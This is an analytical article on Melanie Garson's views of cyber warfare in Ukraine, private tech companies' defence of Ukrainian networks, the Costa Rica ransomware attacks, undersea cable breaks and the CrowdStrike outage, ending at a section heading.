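# Melanie Garson on cyber risk, cyber warfare and AI-enabled cyber threats

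## Garson's work and her view of the limits of cyber war

Melanie Garson is an associate professor of international security at University College London (UCL) and a mediator. She studies how new technology changes conflict and the balance of power between states. According to her MWC Barcelona speaker biography, she trained as a lawyer and worked in the international disputes department of the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer before UCL. Her main course at UCL is "From Cyberwarfare to Robots: The Future of Conflict in the Digital Age". In a 2024 podcast, ITSPmagazine's *Hurricanes, Hacktivists, & HPCs*, she said it covers topics from cyber operations to brain-computer interfaces and the genetic engineering of soldiers. She led work on cyber policy and the geopolitics of technology at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) for four years and had left by early 2025. She is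 an adjunct fellow in technology geopolitics at the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank.

Her argument about Ukraine is spread over three texts. She and Pete Furlong, a colleague at the Tony Blair Institute, wrote the institute's *Disrupters and Defenders* (2022), which came out eleven weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. That July, CTech interviewed her for *The internet is "at risk of fracturing" amid geopolitical unrest*. The fullest version is her chapter in Lewis, Lonergan and colleagues' *Evolving Cyber Operations and Capabilities* (2023), a collection from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The 2024 podcast is the best source for her views on cables, storms and other physical threats to the internet. She has published much less on AI and cyber conflict.

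### What the terms mean

A cyber operation is an action through computer networks to spy on, disrupt or destroy an opponent's systems or data. The term covers very different things. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet-era monument, Russia hit the country with denial-of-service attacks (DDoS), which flood a website or network with traffic from many machines until it stops working. Hours before the 2022 invasion, Russian hackers used a wiper called HermeticWiper on Ukrainian government computers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). A wiper destroys data, whereas ransomware locks or steals it so that the attacker can demand payment, as criminals did in 2021 to Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. Some attackers are hacktivists, who hack for a political cause and are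 not formally part of a state's forces. One example is Killnet, a small hack-for-hire group that began attacking Western targets on Russia's side early in the war.

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems that a society cannot do without, such as fuel pipelines, power, water, hospitals and communications. Garson thinks of the internet's own infrastructure as a stack of layers (the "internet stack"), with cables and satellites at the bottom, then devices and cloud services, and apps and content on top. Cyber-resilience is the ability to keep essential services running during an attack or failure and to recover quickly. James Lewis, who co-edited the CSIS collection, contrasts it with deterrence. A government that relies on deterrence assumes it can talk or frighten an adversary out of attacking, while one that invests in resilience expects to be attacked anyway.

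### The cyber war that people expected

Before February 2022, many experts expected Russia to open the war with a cyber campaign of "shock and awe". Erica Lonergan, another contributor to the CSIS collection, recalls further predictions of a wave of attacks on Western countries and close integration of hacking with fighting on the battlefield. Keir Giles of Chatham House, a London think tank, doubted that tanks would serve Russia's aims, since missiles or a "destructive cyber onslaught" could put pressure on Kyiv more cheaply. After Russia sent in tanks, analysts began to ask where the cyber war was.

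Garson thinks the question rested on a mistake. In her chapter, she writes that observers misunderstood how complex offensive cyber activity is and overlooked its limits in "delivering widespread guaranteed impacts in the same way as kinetic activity". ("Kinetic" is military language for physical force, such as bombs and shells.) She had also mentioned the limits of cyber as a tool in active conflicts in the CTech interview. She does not explain the reasons for these limits at length, but other researchers do, and their explanations fit hers.

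The Carnegie Endowment's *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting* (2023) describes the work that comes before a serious attack. Attackers have to build hidden infrastructure, get into the target's network, secure a foothold, map the whole network and set up a way to send commands before they can start on the tools that will break something or take it over. This access is fragile. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* points out that a routine software update can cut off an intruder's access, and that an intruder who breaks the system may lose a source of intelligence. Attackers therefore have a strong incentive to strike early, before they lose access, and Russia's most prominent attacks did come at the very start of the war and largely faded afterwards.

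Attackers also have trouble predicting how far the damage will spread. In 2017 Russian-linked hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukrainian companies, and it went on to disrupt logistics around the world. Nobody can yet estimate the reach of a self-spreading program as reliably as an artillery officer can estimate the blast radius of a shell.

Russia was still active in cyberspace. Garson cites the CyberPeace Institute, which tracks attacks on civilians and had logged 1,408 cyberattacks and operations by 87 actors in connection with the war. She also gives a second reason for their weak results: companies, volunteers and governments defended Ukraine's networks unusually well. If the limits lie in the nature of cyber operations, any attacker will face them anywhere, but if good defence made the difference, a country with less help might do much worse. Garson does not say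 how much each reason contributed. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, similarly leaves the question open, attributing the small military impact to a combination of Russian shortcomings, Ukrainian and allied defence, the circumstances of this war and the structure of cyberspace.

### Information confrontation

The West was surprised partly because it was looking for the wrong thing. Western militaries usually treat hacking and propaganda as separate activities, whereas Russian doctrine combines them as "information confrontation". Garson cites Russian Defence Ministry statements about disrupting both an opponent's physical networks and its information space to wear down its society.

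Her example is occupied Ukraine, where Russian forces destroyed more than 4,000 mobile base stations, thousands of kilometres of fibre-optic cable and 18 radio broadcast towers. They rerouted internet traffic through Russian networks and threatened to take the equipment of local providers who refused to join. People in these areas lost access to Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app Viber. All of this served to control what Ukrainians could learn and tell each other, though very little of it was hacking in the usual sense.

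Garson therefore says that defence has to cover every layer of the internet stack. A ministry can keep its computers free of malware and still lose contact with a city whose cables now run through Russia. Private companies own most of these layers, so in her view states cannot defend them alone.

The doctrine also makes it harder to say that Russia failed. The CSIS researchers found that cyber operations had no material impact on the battlefield, but they think Russia gained something from them in the Global South, where it spread disinformation to weaken support for Ukraine. If Russia's aim was partly political, the lack of a cyber "bomb" is a poor measure of its success.

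### The Viasat attack

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is the strongest evidence for those who did expect a cyber war. It was well timed and technically accomplished, and it crossed borders. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) gives the sequence of events.

At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, an hour before the invasion, modems inside Ukraine began flooding part of Viasat's KA-SAT broadband network with malicious traffic, a denial-of-service attack that made it hard for ordinary customers to stay connected. Engineers forced these modems offline, but others took their place. The attackers did worse damage through the network's management system, which they had entered by exploiting a badly configured VPN appliance, a device for remote access. From there they reached the section that operators use to control customers' modems, and sent legitimate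 management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting key data in their memory. At around 04:15, modems across much of Europe started dropping off the network, and within about 45 minutes tens of thousands had disconnected.

The security firm SentinelOne later identified AcidRain, a wiper, as the likely tool, and Viasat accepted this. The modems that failed included some that the Ukrainian military and government used, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. In Germany, the energy company Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines. The UK, the US and the EU formally blamed Russia on 10 May.

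No public evidence shows that Russia's hack of Viasat changed the fighting in Ukraine. People still cite the hack as a military success by quoting Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, who was reported in March 2022 as describing a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. Zhora has since said that he meant nearly the opposite. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he explained that Ukraine lost a backup service while its main communications kept working, though he has an obvious interest in playing the damage down.

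The effect did not last, because the attackers never damaged the satellite or the modems' hardware, and a factory reset could restore a disabled modem. Viasat had largely stabilised the network within hours and shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. Ukraine also had other communication channels, and terminals for SpaceX's Starlink satellite network arrived within days. Thousands of civilian customers were still offline in May, however, and the attack may well have affected German wind-farm operators for longer than Ukrainian commanders. Garson gives the attack a modest place, listing it beside the bombing of cables and power facilities among the causes of a fall of up to 33 per cent in Ukrainian internet traffic just after the invasion.

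### The power grid, before and after the invasion

Russia's earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid look more like the cyber war people imagine, because they cut off electricity. In the winter of 2015, hackers disrupted the grid for several hours in what Lonergan calls the first known cyberattack on a state's power grid. She attributes it to APT28, while the CSIS researchers attribute it to Sandworm. Western officials tie both groups to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Furlong and Garson mention a second attack in 2016.

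The 2015 campaign took a lot of work to cut power for only a few hours, and the CSIS researchers describe its effects as limited. But Russia was not openly at war with Ukraine at the time, and it could hardly have bombed a substation while denying that it was fighting. Hacking let it do some damage without openly going to war, but it also warned Ukraine. Carnegie's researchers think Russia's pre-war operations pushed Ukraine and its allies to prepare, possibly to Ukraine's net advantage, and Furlong and Garson describe a joint US-Ukrainian exercise in 2021 that rehearsed the defence of critical infrastructure.

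Once the invasion began, Russia could fire missiles at power stations, and it did. The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026) quotes Natalia Tkachuk, who heads cyber and information security at Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, as saying that Russia sees missiles as "a much easier way to destroy infrastructure". Garson makes the same comparison between cyberattacks and bombs, and Tkachuk's country has faced both.

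### How well the claim stands up

The available data support Garson's view. The CSIS researchers counted 28 Russian cyber campaigns against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020 and scored each for severity from 0 to 10, where 10 means mass death. None scored above 5. They then identified 47 between late November 2021 and early May 2022. Documented intrusions rose by 75 per cent, but their average severity fell. The figures cover only operations that someone detected and publicly attributed, so a very successful operation that stayed secret would be missing.

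It is less clear whether lessons from Ukraine apply to other wars. The Carnegie researchers say three things may have blunted Russia's cyberattacks there and might be absent elsewhere: Russia's peculiar approach to cyber warfare, the amount of outside help Ukraine received, and the skill Ukrainian defenders had gained through years of practice. They add that nobody outside Moscow knows what Russia expected its hackers to achieve. Lewis similarly cautions that a future opponent may not share the Russian army's incompetence. These cautions weaken arguments that use Ukraine to predict what would happen in, for example, a war over Taiwan. They weaken Garson's point about complexity and uncertain effects much less, because it does not depend on who is attacking.

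A case outside Ukraine fits her view. In late December 2025, in severe winter weather, hackers sabotaged more than 30 renewable energy sites in Poland. They knocked out communications and remote control, but electricity and heat supplies continued, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland's energy infrastructure*.

A rival explanation is that Russia held back. Lauren Sukin, an Oxford political scientist, argues in Sukin and Kelloway's *The story of warfare throughout history is really a story of technology* (2025) that Russia has limited its interference because its own forces need connectivity in Ukraine. If she is right, the war is weaker evidence of what cyber operations can do than Garson supposes. But Russia also blew up thousands of base stations, so any restraint was inconsistent.

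The evidence on coordination is more awkward. Bakalynskyi and McDonough (2025) write in *Learning the lessons from Ukraine's fight against Russian cyber warfare* that Russia frequently coordinates cyber-attacks with physical strikes, though they give no count. Ukrainian officials told The Record in February 2026 that hackers now try less often to cause blackouts themselves. Instead, the officials said, hackers map power facilities before a missile strike and stay inside the network afterwards to see what broke, how fast the repairs are going and where the spare parts come from. Virginia Tech's Tech for Humanity Lab (2026), however, finds with medium confidence that there is little coordination between Russian strikes and attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. The two findings can both be true, since spying on a power company differs from sabotaging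 its equipment.

Sabotage has not stopped either. *War in Ukraine's cyberspace*, by Estonia's state cyber agency RIA, calls 2025 the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack of major societal impact. But Oleksandr Potii, the head of Ukraine's cyber agency, says in RIA's *Head of SSSCIP* that there were as many destructive attacks as before and that defenders stopped many of them early. In December 2024, a destructive attack on state databases left Ukrainians unable to sell cars or register marriages digitally for weeks.

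This qualifies Garson's view without contradicting it. She never claimed that cyber operations were useless to an army, and *Disrupters and Defenders* describes their use "in tandem with kinetic military action" as a key feature of modern war. When hackers help to aim a missile, the missile still causes the destruction. However, a narrower statement in her 2023 chapter is now out of date. It said that Ukraine's defenders had limited the ability of cyberattacks to further Russia's physical operations. If Potii and Tkachuk are right, Russia has since found a way for its hackers to help its missile crews while doing very little damage themselves.

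## How companies and volunteers defended Ukraine's networks

Garson also attributes the weak results of Russia's hackers to Ukraine's unusual set of defenders. In *Disrupters and Defenders*, the Tony Blair Institute paper of May 2022, she and Furlong argue that technology companies kept Russia from carrying out part of its strategy. Russia wanted to control what people could see and say online, and the companies that owned the satellites, servers and apps repeatedly obstructed it. Furlong and Garson expected "hard power" to decide the war, but thought the companies had weakened one part of the Russian offensive. A year later, in her chapter in the collection by Lewis and colleagues, Garson makes the same case with more figures and raises more concerns.

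In "Global Tech Companies and the War in Ukraine", a 2022 episode of the podcast *UCL Uncovering Politics*, Garson compared the companies' actions to "deterrence by denial", which usually means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Russia attacked anyway, so the actions she describes made attacks less likely to succeed but did little to discourage them.

### What the companies did

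Furlong and Garson divide the work into four tasks: keeping the internet running, keeping it secure, keeping it accessible, and keeping information available without letting anyone turn it into a weapon.

Starlink is the best-known effort to keep the internet running. A small dish on the ground connects to satellites in low orbit, so people can get online where local cables and phone masts no longer work. On 26 February 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for terminals. By Garson's account, 500 were in the country five days later. SpaceX eventually supplied 5,000 in partnership with the American aid agency USAID, which paid for 1,333 of them. By May more than 150,000 Ukrainians were using the service every day.

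*Building the digital front line* (Schroeder, 2025), an Atlantic Council study based on interviews with technology executives, reports that SpaceX had been working with Ukraine for several weeks before the invasion and was waiting for final approval. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said the company treated the minister's tweet, which is often credited with securing the deal, as the permission.

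The government also had to protect its own records. Ukrainian law had barred it from using cloud services, which left its data on servers inside the country, within range of Russian missiles. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before the invasion. Within ten weeks Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) had helped move public-sector data to the cloud, and Microsoft provided $107 million of technology services for the work. Russia attacked physical data centres in the first weeks of the war, but a government with its registers on servers abroad can keep working after a missile destroys the server room at home. It can still lose those registers to an intruder, as in the December 2024 attack on state databases.

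Other companies hindered Russia by withdrawing their services. Cogent and Lumen, two of the world's largest internet carriers, had sold Russian operators "transit", the long-distance links that carry their traffic to the rest of the world. Both had stopped by 7 March 2022, partly because they feared that Russia could use their networks for attacks. Russian operators had to find other routes. The internet stayed on but became more congested in Russia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Furlong and Garson discuss these withdrawals under keeping the internet running, although they made service worse for users in those countries.

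The main example of keeping networks secure is Microsoft's response to FoxBlade, its name for the HermeticWiper program. Microsoft's threat intelligence centre detected the program on 23 February, the day before the invasion, and helped 19 government bodies and infrastructure operators contain it. A company whose software runs on so many of a country's computers has an advantage, because once its analysts can recognise a malicious program, they can update every machine they protect to detect it. By May, Microsoft had counted more than 237 operations against Ukraine by at least six groups aligned with Russia.

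Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, defended its Ukrainian customers against denial-of-service attacks. On the worst day, 29 October 2022, these attacks made up 39 per cent of traffic to their sites. The company also moved customers' encryption keys out of data centres in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus, where someone might have seized them.

Keeping the internet accessible depended on a handful of little-known companies that run content distribution networks, which store copies of websites on servers around the world so that pages load quickly. Fastly has only about 5 per cent of this market, yet its outage in June 2021 affected Amazon, Reddit and British government sites. Fastly stopped working with Russian companies, while Cloudflare ended its paid services in Russia but kept the free ones, arguing that the Kremlin would celebrate if it left. Many Russians turned to virtual private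 networks (VPNs), which get round national blocks by sending traffic through another country. Demand peaked on 14 March 2022 at 2,692 per cent above average.

Social media platforms handled most of the fight over information. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up a special operations centre with Russian and Ukrainian speakers, and Meta and Twitter quickly removed a deepfake video in which President Zelensky appeared to surrender. Google turned off live traffic data in Ukraine. Researchers in California had used that data to spot the Russian advance before anyone announced it, and Russia could have used it to find Ukrainian troops or crowds of fleeing civilians.

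### How much difference it made

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. They show that the companies were busy, but a count of blocked attacks doesn't measure what those attacks would have done. Microsoft concluded that a new kind of collective defence had "proven stronger than offensive cyber capabilities", a claim the Carnegie Endowment quoted in 2022, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But some defenders were frustrated that outsiders mistook their success for a lack of Russian attacks. Furlong and Garson say it will only become clear over time how far the companies changed the war.

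Dozens of company representatives told Schroeder that they struggled to find out whether their help had worked. The defence also had large gaps. At the end of 2023, hackers disrupted Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest telecoms operator, in one of the most damaging cyberattacks of the war.

Garson conceded on the podcast that the companies' response wasn't really coordinated, and Schroeder's interviews support this. Garson's chapter calls the defenders a "collective cyber defense alliance", which makes them sound more organised than they were. Fedorov says he sent more than 4,000 requests to companies, governments and other organisations in the first month. Ukrainian offices often sent the same request to several companies in the hope that one would answer, so some firms spent time on help that nobody needed. Fedorov's deputy, Alex Bornyakov, has described the early days as chaos.

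Companies helped Ukraine for both moral and business reasons. Nearly everyone Schroeder interviewed mentioned the moral clarity of the war, but many firms also already had staff and customers in Ukraine. Microsoft had agreed in 2020 to a $500 million investment there, including two data centres. Security companies learned a great deal about Russian methods, and one executive called this access "a gold mine". None of the 18 American technology companies in an earlier Georgetown University study of direct assistance to Ukraine had significant financial ties to Russia. The interviews support Garson's 2023 warning that other crises might not be so straightforward. A company with factories in China, for example, would face a much harder choice over Taiwan.

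### The volunteers

Ukraine's volunteers both defended networks and attacked them. According to CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine*, the idea for the IT Army came from a meeting in February 2022 between Fedorov and Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur. Aushev assembled 1,000 to 1,500 specialists to protect companies that run critical infrastructure. The much larger public IT Army mostly attacks Russian targets. Its volunteers lend their computers to denial-of-service attacks, which make up about 90 per cent of its operations, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

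Estimates of its size vary widely, including Garson's own. *Disrupters and Defenders* gives a figure of 300,000 volunteers, and her chapter gives 150,000 to 200,000. The Australian centre gives 300,000 or 400,000. The think tank CEPA counts more than 300,000 members in the group's channel on the messaging app Telegram. Joining a channel takes no skill or commitment, so the number of people who regularly took part was probably far smaller. CSIS puts the international participants in the tens of thousands.

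Ethical hackers, who look for security flaws and report them, were closer to defenders in the ordinary sense. Their work had been illegal on Ukrainian state computers, and the government promised to decriminalise it only in early February 2022. HackenProof, a platform that collects reports of security flaws, invited hackers to report flaws in both Ukrainian and Russian infrastructure. It promised to pass the reports to the Ukrainian authorities, who could patch the flaws in Ukrainian systems and exploit those in Russian ones.

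### The dangers

Garson worries most about relying on people who can change their minds. In October 2022 SpaceX said it could no longer pay for Starlink in Ukraine and asked the Pentagon to take over the cost. Furlong and Garson (2023) warned in *Harnessing the Power of Tech Companies for the Hyperconnected Battlefield* that national sovereignty could come to depend on "the whim of an individual CEO". They thought Ukraine could not put an alternative in place within a year. SpaceX then restricted the use of Starlink for drones, and Shotwell said the company had never intended Starlink for offensive purposes. Garson thought that the restriction might put Ukraine at greater risk and that announcing it publicly might make things worse.

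The word "whim" is a little unfair to SpaceX. Schroeder points out that Starlink serves civilians and governments across a much wider area, and all of them would be in more danger if Russia began treating the network as a military target. SpaceX later created Starshield, a separate network for governments only. Garson's objection still holds, because a private company decided by itself how an army at war could use its main means of communication.

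She was also uneasy about Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, described its support as a commitment of "one year at a time". She contrasted this with America's promise to stand by Ukraine for as long as it takes. That contrast is now weaker, because government support has also proved uncertain. Rattray and Lee (2025) note in *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* that President Trump froze all American foreign aid for 90 days in January 2025.

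Leaving a country can also do unintended harm. Many companies left Russia faster than sanctions required. Garson said on the podcast that if sanctions work best as "a slow turn of a screw", a mass exit undermines them, because it leaves Russia with nothing to lose and Russia turns to Chinese suppliers. The American government exempted internet services in April 2022, but Cogent and Lumen had already left, partly because the policy had been unclear. Meta made a different kind of hurried decision when it temporarily allowed some users to call for violence against Russian soldiers and Vladimir Putin, and it then had to narrow the rule.

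The most serious danger is that Russia might lawfully attack those helping Ukraine. Under the laws of war, an army may target only objects whose destruction or capture would give it a definite military advantage. Garson thinks a technology company could meet this test without realising it. Much would depend on how closely its work was tied to a particular military action, or on whether the data in its cloud belonged to the army. Microsoft insists that its work in Ukraine is entirely defensive. Russia could dispute this by citing Garson's remark on the podcast that the companies' combined actions had "enabled Ukraine's offensive", even though they carried out no cyberattacks.

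Volunteers are even more exposed. Critics accuse the IT Army of attacking civilian businesses, including banks and food delivery services. Pia Huesch, an analyst at RUSI, a London defence think tank, notes in *How Ukraine's volunteer hackers have created a 'coordinated machine' around low-level attacks* that the Ukrainian government denies controlling the group, yet it called for volunteers, gave them instructions and benefits from what they do. Ukraine drafted a law to bring the IT Army into its official cyber forces. Garson thought the law might clarify the position of some individual hackers but would leave companies exposed.

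Executives asked Western governments to tell them more clearly where civilian help ends and military help begins. Schroeder thinks better guidance would help firms judge their risks, but she points out that Russia will decide for itself what to attack and may not care about the law.

### Garson's remedies

Her largest proposal is the Digital Infrastructure Defence Alliance (DIDA). In April 2022 about 60 governments and partners signed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which supports an open and secure global network. Furlong and Garson wanted the signatories to turn it into a working alliance. Members would guarantee the security of one another's internet infrastructure, align their regulations, invest in countries with poor internet access and deal with technology companies together.

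On the podcast Garson called it "a kind of NATO for the internet". If a member lost its connection, the others would come to its aid, much as NATO members promise under Article 5 of their treaty. She was thinking partly of countries whose networks run on Chinese equipment. Such a country might vote with China on internet standards for fear of losing its supplier, and a guaranteed replacement would leave it freer to vote as it liked. In 2023 she and Furlong added that members should promise to fill gaps in each other's supplies of critical technology.

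The idea is appealing, but Garson doesn't say what kind of failure would trigger the guarantee or who would pay for the response. Unlike NATO's members, who own their tanks, DIDA's members would have to borrow most of their satellites and cloud servers from companies. Unless those companies had signed contracts in advance, the alliance would have the same problem Ukraine had with Starlink.

Garson proposes that each company publish a policy explaining when it will intervene in a crisis and when it will withdraw. She also proposes that each have an internal crisis board of senior decision-makers and outside experts, like the centre Meta set up, to apply the policy as events change. If SpaceX had published such a policy, Ukraine would at least have known, before it built its drone operations around Starlink, that the company might object.

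Companies would also join a self-regulatory "geotechnology board", with members from every layer of the internet stack. If a member noticed an outage, the board could work out who was best placed to fix it. It could also stop companies from undermining one another, as when one leaves a country while another tries to keep people there online. In her chapter, Garson adds that companies want a neutral convenor so that this cooperation doesn't look like collusion. She also suggests building geopolitical risk into corporate governance, modelled on the environmental and social standards that many companies already follow. She further suggests consulting civil society groups that know the country concerned.

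Emily McTernan, who interviewed Garson for the podcast, asked why governments should support unelected companies in this role instead of controlling them. Garson replied that both were necessary, but that regulation alone would waste the companies' speed. This answer is reasonable for an emergency like February 2022, but weaker as a defence of self-regulation, since a voluntary board cannot stop a member from pulling out.

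### What happened instead

There is no sign that any government took up DIDA, or that the companies founded a geotechnology board. Garson wrote in 2023 that the Declaration, which was supposed to be the basis for DIDA, had struggled to gain influence. Some companies did improve their own procedures. Google, for instance, had an internal task force that coordinated its aid to Ukraine and looked for products that might cause harm. Schroeder doesn't connect this with Garson's proposals, and the executives she interviewed were still asking governments for basic guidance.

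The Tallinn Mechanism, which ten Western states and Ukraine set up in December 2023, is the closest thing to DIDA in practice, but it is much more modest. It supports one country that is already at war, and nobody guarantees to restore anyone's internet. Ukraine draws up one prioritised list of its civilian cyber needs, and each donor decides what to provide and runs its own programme. By the end of 2024 the mechanism had raised about €200 million for support including equipment, training and help after attacks. A separate group of states, the IT Coalition, supports Ukraine's armed forces and had raised €1.1 billion by May 2025. The United States is only an observer, although most of the companies that the coalition wants to work with are based there.

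Companies and donors can't help efficiently if a dozen offices send them conflicting requests. The Tallinn Mechanism solved this problem, which Garson's proposals hardly address, by giving Ukraine a reason to agree on a single list. But it was slow to set up. Discussions began in early 2023, and the formal launch came nearly two years into the war. Ten friendly governments needed most of a year to agree on how to coordinate aid, so a 60-member alliance with binding guarantees would have taken far longer.

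Rattray and Lee reported in early 2025 that companies were mostly keeping up the licences, training and intelligence they already provided, while new requests and projects had fallen significantly. Rattray runs the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, a network of companies that had delivered more than $40 million of help, so he has inside knowledge but also an interest in more funding. Help slowed partly because Ukraine's networks had held up well and Russian hackers looked less frightening, but also because some helpers were tired, nobody had set aside money for large projects, and nobody could show how much good the earlier help had done.

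This partly confirms Garson's warning that companies could leave as easily as they came. She pictured a powerful executive suddenly withdrawing help, whereas Rattray and Lee describe help that dwindles as funding runs out. Company representatives repeatedly told Schroeder that they couldn't support Ukraine forever without government money. A long-term contract might fix that funding problem, but a published crisis policy wouldn't.

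Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, think there is a more basic problem than companies withdrawing their services, because an army can lose some control of its decisions even while a company stays loyal. A company such as Palantir, whose software combines satellite images, intercepted data and other intelligence for commanders, affects how an army sees the battlefield. It also has investors who want to hear that its products work. The paper's argument is mostly conceptual, and Bienvenue and colleagues admit that nobody has done much to verify Palantir's claim to drive most Ukrainian targeting. Still, the paper identifies a danger that Garson's remedies would do little to reduce, because they aim to make companies more reliable partners and would probably deepen the dependence.

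Ukraine has dealt with some of this by building its own tools. Its Delta system began as a digital map of the battlefield and grew into software that most of the armed forces now use. In September 2024 the government also banned official use of Telegram because Russia could exploit data from it. Two years earlier, Furlong and Garson had praised the app as a channel that both the government and the public relied on. Building tools at home has limits, since writing mapping software is far easier than launching thousands of satellites.

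## Ransomware, broken cables and faulty updates

Ukraine had rich allies, years of practice and the goodwill of the largest technology companies. Most countries can't count on any of these, and many of the threats to their networks have nothing to do with an invading army. Garson therefore wants governments to prepare for failure from any cause. A hospital that can't open its patients' records has much the same problem whether a gang locked them or a supplier sent out a faulty update.

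She makes the case most fully in *Seismic Shifts, Solar Storms and Stalled Systems* (2024), published two weeks after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The Tony Blair Institute's earlier commentary, *Cyber-Resilience Is Not Just for Conflict (or October)* (2022), deals mainly with ransomware. Garson worked at the institute at the time but may not have written it, so it is safest to treat it as the institute's view. She had made its main argument in a July 2022 interview.

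### The attacks on Costa Rica

On 17 April 2022, Conti, a Russian ransomware gang, began attacking the government of Costa Rica. The institute counts about 30 public institutions among the victims, while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Costa Rican Cybersecurity Policy with Minister Paula Bogantes* puts the number at over 27. Conti demanded $10 million, and the government refused. Trade halted and government employees went unpaid, according to AS/COA's podcast *LatAm in Focus*. Rodrigo Chaves, the newly elected president, declared a national emergency, and Conti doubled its demand. A second gang, Hive, later attacked the social security fund, and the country's medical appointment system collapsed. Americas Quarterly reports that about 30,000 medical procedures were cancelled and that most public employees had gone back to pen and paper.

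Conti also appealed directly to the public. It told Costa Ricans to "go to your government and organize rallies" to demand that the ransom be paid, and suggested that a government unable to cope might be worth changing. Garson told CTech that this kind of cybercrime had become "politically extraordinarily dangerous". She thinks governments that worry about foreign bots telling people how to vote should also prepare for this sort of pressure. Costa Rica never paid, and Conti fell apart because the group split over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which it had supported.

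The institute estimates the damage at $30 million a day, plus about $20 million to restore the systems. The World Bank's *Building cyber resilience at national scale* (2026) puts the losses at up to 2.4 per cent of GDP. Costa Rica's economy was worth a little under $70 billion in 2022, so that comes to roughly $1.6 billion, or about eight weeks at $30 million a day. The two figures are consistent, but neither text explains its method and they may share an origin. If they are even roughly right, Conti's final demand was less than one day's losses, which makes paying tempting, though prevention also looks cheap compared with losses on that scale.

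### Why poorer states may be easier targets

Garson explains that it is easier to "be a pickpocket than rob a bank". Rich countries strengthened their defences after the invasion of Ukraine, and the institute thinks some criminals also wanted to stay out of a conflict between states. Meanwhile, poorer governments were putting health, tax and identity services online faster than they were paying to secure them. Many felt safe because they were not involved in the conflict over Ukraine. Gangs looking for an easy ransom would therefore target them.

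There is good evidence that these countries were badly prepared. The institute cites an estimate that 90 per cent of African businesses have no cybersecurity protocols, and it describes an attack in Montenegro that affected ten state institutions for at least 20 days. It is harder to show that criminals moved there from elsewhere, because the same commentary lists big attacks in richer countries too, including one on a Los Angeles school district with 600,000 students and others in Australia. Costa Rica is also an awkward example, because it had joined the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, in 2021, and the gang that attacked it openly backed Russia and so was hardly avoiding geopolitics. The safer conclusion is that a state which digitalises without paying for security will suffer more when it is attacked.

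### Broken cables

Garson says undersea cables carry more than 97 per cent of internet traffic. When a cable breaks, its traffic usually moves to other cables, which can then become congested, causing slow or failing connections far from the break.

Four cables in the Red Sea were damaged in February 2024, during the Houthi attacks on ships there, and according to Garson, traffic between East and West fell by 25 per cent. In March, natural events on the seabed damaged four more cables, and West Africa lost a quarter of its connectivity. In May, further damage disrupted connections in Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda, and the US embassy in Tanzania closed for two days. Garson told ITSPmagazine that Houthi channels on Telegram had been showing pictures of the cable network and talking about throwing the West into the dark, but she left open whether anyone had cut the Red Sea cables on purpose.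 Repairs were only starting in August because crews first had to negotiate access.

A country without a spare cable is much worse off. Garson notes in her 2023 chapter that Tonga went nearly five weeks without internet after a volcanic eruption damaged its cable. She worries most about Taiwan, because it makes many of the world's semiconductors, attracts a great many cyberattacks and lies in an earthquake zone. When an earthquake struck in 2024, people asked her about the supply of chips, but she thought of the cables, because an earthquake in 2006 had knocked out many of them across the region (she said 22).

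Other writers are less worried about cables. Stronge (2025), in *Securing Global Communications*, points out that fishing and dragged anchors cause the vast majority of faults. The essay *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* describes the network as remarkably resilient in peacetime because of spare routes and shared repair costs, and warns that some security measures could undermine this resilience. Garson partly agrees, calling the outages so far "disruptive rather than devastating".

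Stronge's point supports Garson's general argument better than it supports her warnings about the Houthis. If accidents cause most of the damage, spare routes and fast repairs will help more than naval patrols. In his written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), Stronge treats the concentration of cables as a critical vulnerability and complains of growing bureaucratic delays. In *Undersea Cables, Geoeconomics, and Security in the Indo-Pacific*, Govella (2025) similarly wants governments to consider licensing, maintenance and repair as well as investment and construction.

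### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty security software update that crashed the Windows computers that installed it. The update affected only 1 per cent of Windows PCs, and the company withdrew it within about an hour, but Garson cites an estimated cost of $5.4 billion, mostly to Fortune 500 companies. By her figures, that is more than the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, which hit 150 countries and cost about $4 billion.

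The update did so much harm because airlines and hospitals run CrowdStrike's software on many machines, and many of them crashed at once. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of these by hand. Criminals then posed as CrowdStrike's support staff to get into other systems. Less than two weeks later, attackers flooded Microsoft with traffic, and the company's defences made the attack worse.

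### The "kill web" and the bottom of the stack

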